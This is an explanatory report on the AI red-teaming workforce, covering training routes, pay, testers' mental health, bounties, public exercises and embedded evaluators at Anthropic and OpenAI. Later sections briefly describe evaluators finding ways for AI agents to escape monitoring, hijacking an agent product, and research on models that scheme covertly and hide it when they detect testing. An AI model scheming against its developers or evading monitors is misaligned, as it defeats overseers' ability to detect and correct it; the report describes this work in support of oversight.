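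People who develop red-teaming methods have similar backgrounds. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. The researchers prepared for the interviews by reading the participants' published work, so the sample probably leaves out people who test products without publishing.

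Organisers can borrow subject experts for the parts of an exercise that need them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which sorts earlier manual exercises by who took part, lists about twice as many with domain experts as with expert red-teamers. Subject experts are especially useful for grading. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend having cybersecurity experts judge whether an AI agent's code is dangerous. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and most people who ask for security help are defenders. A novice wouldn't know which refusals were mistakes. All three work for Scale AI, which sells red-teaming and so benefits when buyers think they need experts.

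Novices can still produce findings. For an early exercise, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". More than 2,000 volunteers took part in the 2023 DEF CON exercise, which the organisers made simple enough for children who couldn't program. At the retailer, a new call-centre employee could write realistic customer messages on the first day. But Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers tend to repeat harms that are quick to produce, so someone with more experience has to choose the targets.

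### Is there a shortage?

Employers often say they can't find skilled people. In a 2026 survey by Pentera, which sells security-testing software, 50% of 300 US security leaders named a lack of internal expertise among their main obstacles to securing AI infrastructure, and only 17% named their budget. Limited knowledge of where their organisation used AI came second, at 48%, and a lack of suitable tools third, at 36%. Ryan Dory, a director at Pentera, concluded in a Hacker News article on the results that skills are a bigger barrier than money.

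The survey is weak evidence of a shortage of red-teamers. It covered protecting AI infrastructure in general, which includes much work that red-teamers don't do. A company could also lack internal expertise without ever having advertised a job. Budget and expertise are linked, because some of these companies could presumably fill the gap by paying more. Pentera also has an interest in the result, since software is easier to sell to companies that have money but not enough skilled staff.

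In a larger survey for their *2025 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report*, the training company SANS and its certification body, GIAC, questioned nearly 3,400 cybersecurity and HR managers. Of the cybersecurity leaders, 52% said their real problem was a lack of people with the right skills, not a lack of people. Helen Patton, a former security chief who works at Cisco, said that cybersecurity doesn't have a talent shortage. She thinks employers struggle to work out which skills a job needs and to find people who have them.

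SANS sells courses and GIAC sells certificates, so both gain if employers see training as the answer. Their survey also found that managers rank certificates second among hiring qualifications, behind technical ability and ahead of degrees and experience. The survey covered cybersecurity as a whole, and 52% is a narrow majority.

The UK roadmap is the best evidence from an organisation that sells neither training nor tests. It estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance in the UK, at more than 524 companies. Assurance is much wider than red-teaming and includes audits and advice on governance. Firms told the government that they had difficulty finding employees with the full range of skills, and smaller firms in particular said they struggled to attract and keep them. The government has an interest too, because it wants the industry to grow. Its account of the shortage also comes largely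 from employers, who gain if the state pays for training they would otherwise have to provide.

Much of this evidence also fits Patton's view that employers have not defined the jobs or trained people to do them. When firms ask for the full range of skills in one person, they create part of the shortage themselves. A study of AI auditors' skills by the government and the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. Official occupational standards include the skills auditors need, but don't mention AI auditing or explain how to combine those skills. The red-teamer's job is just as loosely defined in China, where Ren and colleagues found engineers, product managers and outsourced staff doing or running the work alongside dedicated testers.

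Many people also want to enter the field. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety and security, had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026. Most of these applicants couldn't lead a red-team exercise, and many may not want to. Both sides are probably right about different groups, with plenty of beginners but too few people experienced enough to run an exercise or train others. Long-unfilled vacancies and rapidly rising pay would be better evidence of a shortage of experienced testers than managers' opinions, but neither the roadmap nor the two surveys give figures on vacancies or pay for red-teamers.

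In response, the UK government plans to turn assurance into a profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, followed by certification or a register of professionals. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, this part of the work is led by the computing institute BCS, which had already called for a register. A recognised certificate could help small buyers judge whether a tester is competent. Requiring one from everyone on a team would be a mistake, because it would exclude people like the retailer's heating engineer, who would never take the exam.

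### Routes into the work

**Research fellowships** are the most selective route. At MATS, about one applicant in 18 received an offer in summer 2026. Its winter 2027 programme lasts 12 weeks and gives each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and free housing. The stipend and computing total $43,200, enough to pay for 216 expert hours at the retailer's rate of $200. Applicants submit a general application, and those for the main technical track then take research and coding tests. Mentors make the final choice.

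MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, fields that cover far more than red-teaming. A more detailed analysis by MATS relies on a voluntary survey, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. The analysis also gives conflicting figures for the share of respondents at AI safety organisations. A table shows at least 83% in every cohort, while the summary gives a range that starts at 50%. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people named better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Some of the benefit may therefore come from employers trusting MATS's selection, which helps fellows get jobs but adds less to the supply of skilled people. In *Impact Analyst*, an advertisement for a job measuring its results, MATS describes its understanding of its own impact as "more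 qualitative than it should be".

**Intensive courses** are shorter. ARENA teaches technical AI safety in London for five weeks and arranges housing. In 2026 it chose about 30 of 571 applicants, using a coding test and interviews, and 26 finished. Only one week covered evaluating language models, the subject closest to red-teaming. Participants' average self-rating in this subject rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, though people who have just enjoyed a course may overrate themselves. Six participants left with full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, all secured before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes that began because they attended.

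ML4Good runs free eight-day residential bootcamps, with separate tracks for technical work and governance. People with jobs can study part-time on TARA, which meets on Saturdays and uses ARENA's curriculum. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that participants gave themselves, on average, a 41.8% chance of finishing that curriculum alone. This is only a guess by people who had chosen a taught course, but it suggests that free teaching material doesn't remove the need for classes.

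**People who move from penetration testing** probably need the least new training. They already know how to agree on rules of engagement, record what they did and explain a weakness to the people who must fix it. They have to learn how to test a system that may answer the same question differently each time, and how to work with experts on harms unrelated to computers. SANS advertises a course for them called *Adversarial AI – Penetration Testing AI Systems*, but its page gives no evidence of what graduates go on to do. The UK roadmap says that cybersecurity training provides some of the skills for AI auditing, but that there is no clear route into the field. Only one of ARENA's 26 participants came from a cybersecurity job, so the fellowships and courses may be missing a good source of recruits.

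**Competitions and public exercises** let people show what they can do without a degree or a previous job. Many are open to anyone, while others select their participants. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of safeguards against jailbreaks, Anthropic invited 405 outside testers, most of whom had applied through a public web page. An AI model scored applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the highest scorers got in. Ethics is a sensible criterion because testers could misuse any way they find past the safeguards, but it is hard to judge from a form. Gillespie and colleagues say that outside experts sometimes receive job opportunities, credits or recognition instead of money, but they don't say how many get a job.

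Contract testing pays from the start and sometimes requires no previous training, but it may not lead to a career. Gillespie and colleagues warn that outsourced data work offers little or no career development.

None of the published results from MATS or ARENA compares alumni with similar applicants who were rejected. People chosen over 17 other applicants would often have found work in the field anyway. A funder could ask either programme to track applicants who narrowly missed a place, which would show much more clearly what the training adds.

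### Why more course places may not be enough

A course can teach people the basics, but they also need supervised practice on real systems, and only experts can provide it. A simple model shows how this limits the growth of the workforce:

g = skp − a

where:

- g is the yearly growth in the number of experts, as a share of the current number.
- s is the share of experts who supervise trainees.
- k is the number of trainees each supervisor takes in a year.
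- p is the pass rate, the share of trainees who become experts.
- a is attrition, the share of experts who leave each year.

Suppose there are 100 experts, of whom 20 supervise two trainees each. If 70% of the 40 trainees pass, the field gains 28 experts. If 15 experts leave, it ends the year with 113. Annual growth is 0.2 × 2 × 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.13, or 13%, and at that rate the workforce doubles in a little under six years. These inputs and the changes in this table are invented.

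| Change | Yearly growth | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 5.7 |
| Twice as many course places, same supervisors | 13% | 5.7 |
| Pass rate rises from 70% to 80% | 17% | 4.4 |
| Attrition falls from 15% to 10% | 18% | 4.2 |
| 30% of experts supervise, instead of 20% | 27% | 2.9 |
| Each supervisor takes 1.2 trainees, instead of two | 2% | 39 |

Extra course places make no difference here because supervisors are already full. If courses train 80 people and supervisors can take only 40, the other 40 have to wait or find different work. More course places would help if supervisors had vacancies because too few people had learnt the basics, or if a larger choice of candidates raised the pass rate. MATS has about 18 applicants for every offer, so a shortage of candidates seems unlikely for that kind of work, though there may be one for skills such as Yoruba or toxicology.

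The last row uses a real ratio from MATS, which had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. The comparison is loose, because MATS is moving to three programmes a year and a mentor could take part in more than one. But 10 or 12 weeks is probably too short to turn a beginner into someone who can lead an exercise. If supervisors took more trainees, each trainee would get less attention. Doubling k to four would leave the number who pass unchanged if it halved the pass rate.

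Supervision also takes experts away from testing. If supervising takes half of a person's time, a team of 100 experts does the testing work of 90 when 20 of them supervise, and of 85 when 30 do. After a year, however, 30 supervisors would have produced a workforce of 127 doing the work of 108 full-time testers, compared with about 102 if there were 20 supervisors. The loss lasts less than a year, but an employer with a launch next month may still refuse to accept it. A funder could pay an evaluator for its experts' teaching time and make the teaching a condition of the grant.

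Workforce growth of 13% a year would be far too slow for the UK's ambitions. The government says the assurance industry could grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to more than £18.8 billion in 2035, or about 30% a year. After 11 years at 13%, the workforce would be 3.8 times its present size, while the industry would be nearly 19 times as large. Each worker would have to produce about five times as much, and software would probably provide only part of that increase.

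### Pay and insecure work

Attrition matters as much as training in this model. If more than 28% of experts left each year, the workforce would shrink. Some people leave the field, while others move to a better-paying employer, often an AI company, and are lost only to the evaluator that trained them. If outside evaluators lost 10% of their experts to developers each year, on top of the original 15%, their workforce would grow by 3% a year and take over 23 years to double. Too little information about red-teamers' pay is public to say how much evaluators would have to offer to keep them.

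Employees at large companies usually have secure jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming task and that confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. Companies also send much of the work to outside suppliers, often overseas, where workers have less protection.

One such project tested competitors' chatbots for Meta. Mint's *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini*, which summarises a 2026 WIRED investigation, reports that hundreds of workers at the contractor Covalen pretended to be under 18 and recorded how chatbots replied. They submitted more than 45,000 prompts in one round. One spreadsheet contained 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Former workers said that staff feared accidentally causing a chatbot to produce child sexual abuse material,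 or ending up storing it. Meta described the testing as responsible, standard industry practice. The tests may well have been useful, since chatbots do talk to distressed teenagers. But the fears suggest that nobody had told these workers clearly what to do if either happened.

Insecure contracts can also make testing worse. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that hiring by the project brings in a wider range of people, who may find more unexpected failures. But contract workers often lack employer health insurance, and those who leave take what they have learnt with them.

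### Psychological harm

Much red-teaming, such as searching for leaked addresses, is no more upsetting than other office work. But testers who check whether a model will produce hate speech or assist with child abuse have to try to produce the material they want to prevent. Gillespie and colleagues describe how such a tester adopts the persona of a harasser or a terrorist, invents a plan that this person might follow and then judges what the model produces. Unlike content moderators, who mostly see what other people have made, these testers take part in making the material. This can lead to moral injury, the distress that people feel after acting against their own values.

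There is little direct evidence of how often red-teaming harms the mental health of those who do it. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work. But Anthropic measured its crowdworkers' well-being during an early red-teaming exercise and found that they felt positive about their tasks. *AURA* (2024) surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22, but it covered content moderators and data labellers as well as red-teamers. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes psychological research on red-teamers as limited.

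Most of the argument therefore rests on comparisons with other jobs. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 content moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress, though distressed moderators may have been more willing to respond. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), another study of moderators, says its results don't show that the job causes mental health problems, but it suggests that repeated exposure, pressure from employers and poor support could put red-teamers at similar risk.

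Pendse and colleagues also describe an experiment that tested whether pretend harm can cause real stress. Participants in virtual reality gave electric shocks to a simulated learner when she answered questions wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text, which is closer to using a chatbot. The experiment was short, so it can't show the effects of doing such work for a year.

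The risk may be greatest for the people whose knowledge is hardest to replace. A tester who has experienced racism may think of prompts that nobody else on the team would, but then has to read the model's replies. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming* warns that companies could take insights from people in such communities without protecting or recognising those people. Gillespie and colleagues raise the same concern about companies that rely on their own minority employees for this work.

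### Protections for testers

Some protections cost almost nothing. Gillespie and colleagues list warnings about upsetting content, regular breaks, and the right to refuse a topic or choose one that a tester can tolerate. Pendse and colleagues borrow others from professions with similar strains:

- Actors use routines to leave a role behind after a performance. Red-teamers could keep a separate account for playing attackers, and discuss afterwards how the work felt as well as what it found.
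- Social workers cope better with a varied caseload, so managers could rotate testers between disturbing topics and ordinary ones.
- Photographers who cover wars watch for changes in their own sleep, drinking or mood, and limit their exposure when these appear.
- Content moderators value talking to colleagues who have seen the same things. Employers could pay experienced testers to provide this support, and tell everyone which fixes resulted from their findings.

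Nobody has shown that these measures work for red-teamers, and Pendse and colleagues present them as proposals. The evidence from moderators is mixed. In one study, moderators who talked to colleagues or had mental health services available were less distressed, but those who used the services were no less distressed. The users may have been the most distressed to begin with, so this doesn't prove that counselling is useless. Some moderators avoided counselling because they feared that counsellors would report back to their employer. An independent provider that clearly promised confidentiality would address that fear.

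Low use of a support service is also weak evidence that testers don't need it. The organisers of the DEF CON exercise described it as safe because nobody had used the therapists on call. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may stay away because of stigma, or because they don't recognise that they need help. Confidentiality agreements make this worse if testers think they can't talk about their work at all. Pendse and colleagues suggest that such agreements may cover the weaknesses testers find but not how the work made them feel. An employer could state this distinction in the contract.

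Even protections that take up a lot of testing time might be worthwhile if they keep people in the job. Suppose a half-hour discussion at the end of each eight-hour day takes up 6% of testing time and lowers yearly attrition from 15% to 12%. In the pipeline model, the workforce would grow by 16% a year instead of 13%, and the extra people would make up for the lost time in under three years. The effect on attrition is a guess, but an employer could measure it by introducing the discussions in some teams before others.

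Individual coping methods can't replace secure employment and health insurance. Pendse and colleagues propose a professional body, similar to the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA, that could negotiate paid recovery time and help contract workers get health insurance. Such a body would take years to build. In the meantime, a company that buys tests involving disturbing content from a supplier can write basic protections into the contract, including testers' right to refuse a topic, access to independent counselling and a clear procedure for handling illegal material.

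## Buying testing from outside

An organisation that can't hire enough skilled testers, or couldn't keep them busy, can buy testing in four ways. It can contract experts, offer a bounty for findings, sponsor a public exercise, or admit embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. These options differ in what the organisation gets and in who bears the risk of finding nothing.

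| Form | What the money buys | Who bears the risk of finding nothing | Access testers need | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Salaries all year | The employer | Full access, already in place | Failures that depend on how the system works | Harms that nobody on the team would think of |
| Contracted experts | Hours, or an agreed piece of work | The buyer | A test copy, documents and someone to answer questions | Specialist failures within the agreed scope | Anything outside the scope or too slow for the deadline |
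| Bounty | Valid findings | The entrants | Usually just the product and permission to attack it | Failures that are easy to prove | Harms that people dispute, and failures in private systems |
| Public exercise | Recruitment, a test website and staff to run it | The sponsor, and participants who give their time | A simple interface | Everyday and local harms | Failures that take weeks or inside knowledge to find |
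| Embedded evaluators | A judgement on a developer's safety claims | Whoever funds the evaluator | Unreleased models, training records, logs and staff | Failures in training and internal use | Whatever they have no time to read or no permission to see |

### Staff or contractors

The choice between hiring and buying depends partly on how much testing there is to do. Suppose a tester would cost the heater retailer $200,000 a year, including overheads, and could test for 1,600 hours (these figures are invented, like those in this section's other worked examples). If the retailer used all those hours, each would cost $125, compared with $200 from a contractor. But it would pay the salary even when it had nothing to test, so hiring would be cheaper only above 1,000 hours a year. The retailer had good reason to buy only about 363 hours for its three systems, so hiring would cost more. One employee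 also couldn't replace both the security tester and the heating engineer.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says internal teams know their systems deeply, while outside assessors bring independent methods, specialist skills and a fresh view. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* is more critical of internal teams. It argues that their members may know too much about a system to approach it as an outsider would, that they tend to use the developer's list of harms instead of one that users might write, and that their backgrounds may be too similar.

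Outside specialists can show that flaws that seem harmless are exploitable, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, did when it tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the CAISI team found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. After more analysis, the team combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. Under a contract that ended with the first report, the flaws would have been recorded as harmless. The work required expertise in both ordinary software security and AI agents, and early access had given the team time to learn the product's design. CAISI was working under a voluntary agreement, but a company buying similar help would need to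 allow for the same time and access.

A buyer who contracts for expert time pays even if the testers find nothing, whether the price is hourly or fixed. A contractor paid by the hour earns more by working slowly, while one paid a fixed price earns more per hour by stopping after the easy findings. A buyer who agrees a fixed price should therefore specify the number of hours or attempts and ask for the full log.

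The contract should also cover retesting after fixes. When AISI couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that this left the public with only OpenAI's word. A buyer has the same problem on a smaller scale if only the people who made a fix check it.

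### The price of a bounty

Suppose a developer offers $25,000 to the first person who gets past a model's safeguards. Fifty people enter and spend 40 hours each, and there is an 80% chance that at least one succeeds. The prize then costs the sponsor $20,000 on average for 2,000 hours of work, or $10 an hour. The same money would buy 100 hours from experts at $200 an hour.

The bounty is therefore the better purchase only if experts are less than 20 times as productive per hour as the average entrant. They may well exceed that, since many entrants in open contests are beginners. But the average matters less in a contest than in a team, because the sponsor needs only one success. A bounty can attract someone with an unusual idea whom the sponsor would not have thought to hire.

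If the entrants work independently and are equally good, an 80% chance of a winner means that each has about a 3.2% chance of success. That figure can be used to calculate how attracting more or fewer entrants would change the chance of a winner.

| Entrants | Hours worked | Chance of a winner | Average cost of the prize | Average pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 | 55% | $13,800 | $13.80 |
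| 50 | 2,000 | 80% | $20,000 | $10.00 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 96% | $24,000 | $6.00 |
| 200 | 8,000 | 99.8% | $25,000 | $3.10 |

Sponsors get more testing for their money when more people enter, but entrants earn less on average. With 200 entrants instead of 50, the sponsor gets four times the hours for 25% more money, while average pay falls by more than two thirds.

Much of the extra work is duplication. Among 50 entrants, an average of 1.6 will get past the safeguards, but only the first wins the money, so about half of the successes earn nothing. With 200 entrants, that share rises to about 84%. Entrants also have a reason to hide their failed ideas from each other, so many will repeat them, which a contracted team could avoid by sharing notes. If half of the 2,000 hours were spent repeating other people's attempts and added nothing, the chance of a winner would fall from 80% to 55%.

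Duplicate findings still help the sponsor decide what to fix first. If five strangers independently find the same weakness, attackers will probably find it too, so the sponsor should fix it sooner than a weakness that only one person found. A small payment for each duplicate would encourage people to report them.

The $10 an hour also leaves out the cost of checking entries. If each of the 50 entrants submits ten reports and an expert spends 15 minutes on each, checking takes 125 hours and costs $25,000, which is more than the sponsor pays in prize money on average. A sponsor can reduce this cost by accepting only reports with a complete log and by using software to repeat each attempt before a person reviews it. These steps work best for harms that nearly everyone would recognise, such as a leaked address.

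In the contest with 50 entrants, each person has a 1.6% chance of winning the prize, so a week's work earns $400 on average. Someone who had to take a week off unpaid from a job paying $25 an hour would lose $1,000 in wages. The people who can afford to enter are likely to be students with free time, well-paid specialists with free evenings, and people whose employers let them take part. A nurse who works shifts and knows which medical advice would be dangerous probably won't enter.

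The sponsor could spread the same $20,000 more evenly by paying every entrant $200 and cutting the prize to $12,500. Everyone would then earn at least $5 an hour. But the sponsor would have to pay $10,000 even if nobody won, and it would need a way to exclude people who signed up for the $200 and did no work. Entrants also need a promise that the company won't sue or ban them for testing in good faith.

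If nobody wins the $25,000 prize, the sponsor keeps the money but can't tell how secure its model is without knowing how hard people tried. The prize could go unclaimed whether 50 people worked for 40 hours or gave up after 20 minutes. Sponsors should log attempts, or at least ask entrants how many hours they spent.

It also makes sense to run a bounty after a contracted test, because otherwise the sponsor might pay $25,000 for a publicly known weakness like the one AISI's experts exploited in 10 minutes.

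Some AI prizes have been much larger. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that the two organisations launched a $500,000 red-teaming challenge on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. That sum would buy 2,500 expert hours at $200 an hour, or 50,000 hours at the worked example's rate of $10. But scheming is a difficult subject for a prize because judges would have to decide whether an entry showed scheming or an ordinary mistake, and entrants might miss scheming if the model behaved well during testing. The same research found that models often became more aware that they were under evaluation, which can hide scheming without removing the aims behind it.

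A sponsor can also pay for tests instead of findings. In December 2023 METR advertised a bounty for ideas, detailed specifications and finished tasks that would measure what AI agents can do on their own. Contributors to this sort of bounty can be useful even if the model passes every test they write.

### Public exercises

Public exercises can recruit people whom companies and prizes don't usually reach. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* discusses three large exercises from late 2024, all organised with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that promotes AI evaluation.

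The largest published enrolment was 457 people, for a pilot exercise in NIST's programme for Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any US resident aged 18 or over could join online. During September and October, participants tried to produce as many failures as possible from three language models in three scenarios. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Such scenarios are practical for an open exercise because participants need no security training to recognise the failures, and the results would be of little use to a criminal. However, they give little evidence of how the same models would respond to someone looking for help with a weapon.

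The 30 highest scorers went on to an exercise in October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. Working in two teams, they tested office software and other AI products that four owners had submitted. They looked for failures in six categories from NIST's list of risks for generative AI, and also judged whether the list helped a red team. That judgement is useful because many organisations plan their tests around such lists.

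An open exercise is a cheap way to find talented people for a smaller team without asking for degrees or previous jobs. About one participant in 15 made the team. But if the score depends on how many failures people produce, those who score well may be the ones who repeat the easy ones. To choose a good team, an organiser could give more points for a new type of failure than for another example of an old one.

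The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural bias in nine Asia-Pacific countries and languages, partly in person and partly online. It produced data for new benchmarks, and Singapore's government is continuing the work. Testing for cultural bias across countries is probably the strongest use of public exercises, because a company would find it expensive to hire local experts in nine countries.

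*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* concludes that public exercises can produce meaningful results and spread to other countries. It doesn't report the number of failures found, the success rate or any list of fixes, so funders can't use it to calculate the cost per finding. Several of its authors work for the organisations that ran the exercises, Humane Intelligence and the Singapore authority. Enrolment figures can also overstate effort, because some people who sign up for an online event may never start. A better test would have an internal team and public participants examine the same system, then count the failures that only one group found.

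Sponsors should also expect public exercises to miss some faults. These exercises usually test released products or simple copies of them, and participants have a few hours or days. They are unlikely to find a fault in a model's training, or in how a developer's own staff use a model before release.

### How embedded evaluation began

Embedded evaluators are meant to look for those faults. Before 2026, companies mostly brought in outsiders to measure what a model could do and look for gaps in its safeguards. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

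A similar exercise followed at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found ways for agents to escape monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, though the two evaluators had not checked the fixes.

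In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same kind of access on 12 September.

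Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for five things:

- Evaluators should be independent, with full control over what they write. No AI company should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on what they find.
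- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and redactions should be narrow and limited in time.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example through lawsuits. Evaluators also need to know that their funding will continue.
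- Access should match that of senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with employees. Customers' data can stay off limits.

The ban on pay that depends on findings is the opposite of how a bounty works. Both rules make sense, because a sponsor can check a bounty claim by repeating it, while readers of an evaluator's report usually can't check its overall judgement and have to trust the evaluator. Paying an evaluator more for bad news would undermine that trust as much as paying more for good news. Many of the letter's signatories work for evaluators, which would gain business if companies accepted its conditions, though the conditions would also rule out some profitable contracts.

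### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a team from METR had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second. The first tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which is checking the part of Anthropic's August risk report that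 deals with chemical and biological weapons. So METR is the only one of Anthropic's evaluators with the access that Amodei described. Work with the others, including Accenture's AI business, is at an early stage.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their tasks:

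- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of model behaviour that OpenAI runs after the main part of training.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.
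- Apollo Research, which studies scheming, will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

If Apollo's team works full time for 17 weeks, it will put in about 4,080 hours, roughly 28 times the 144 hours that the three outside investigators spent on OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo's hours would cost $816,000 at the retailer's rate. Apollo's terms still differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic and from those of the summer pilot.

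| | Summer pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six | Six |
| Time | Three weeks | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Four months |
| Limits on access | Some technical staff only; company while on site | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods only; staff whom OpenAI selects |
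| Publication | A broad summary, without disclosing redactions | No company veto on findings about risks, incidents and practices; METR can question redactions publicly | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Many researchers said that OpenAI's agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee approaches Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This might deter employees from raising serious complaints. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that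 no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had fired him by then, so he is hardly neutral, but he knew better than most critics what access the earlier investigators had needed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises AI companies, thought all four assessors were good choices and the work was valuable, even though it did not meet Altman's commitment.

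### Why evaluators want to be inside

One reason to give evaluators deep access is that testing a finished model has limits. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to examine more than a model's replies, including its internal workings.

Testers can't answer some questions without inside access. Apollo will assess OpenAI's claims that training gave its models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring a model's reasoning would reveal it. An outsider with an ordinary account could try to bring out the behaviour, but would learn almost nothing about the other claims. Apollo needs the training data and rewards to judge the claim about training, and OpenAI's own records to judge the claim about internal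 use.

Embedded evaluators can also vouch for facts that a company can't publish. Anthropic says some of its safety information, such as details of its computing and training, would help malicious people or has commercial value. Apollo Research argues that an outsider can read this material and publish only the conclusion. It also argues that evaluators can spread the cost of rare expertise over several developers, since few companies would build a large team to study scheming. That saving depends on many developers admitting evaluators. If only one does, the evaluator has a single customer and strong reasons to please it.

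Talking with employees may matter as much as reading documents. Von Arx says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An evaluator can't ask to see a log they don't know exists, but an engineer who uses it every day might mention it in conversation.

### Can six people check a large developer?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. He says large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the access agreement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

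The figures from the Hugging Face incident support Krell's concern. Reading the agents' 70,000 messages at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours, or nearly five weeks for six people who did nothing else. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, said that the AI agents that helped them often produced work that was wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

Six people can do much better if they choose a narrow question. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen records and find no misbehaviour, they can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than 0.1% of all records contain misbehaviour they would recognise. At ten minutes per record, the reading would take them about two weeks. The sample might still miss something that happened in a single training run, so they also need to search the places where trouble is most likely. Agreements that name a particular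 claim or training run, as Apollo's and METR's do at OpenAI, are more realistic for a small team than a promise to check everything, provided the evaluator has a say in which one is chosen.

### Independence and the right to publish

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. Anthropic could also end the arrangement whenever it liked, which a bank can't do with its regulator.

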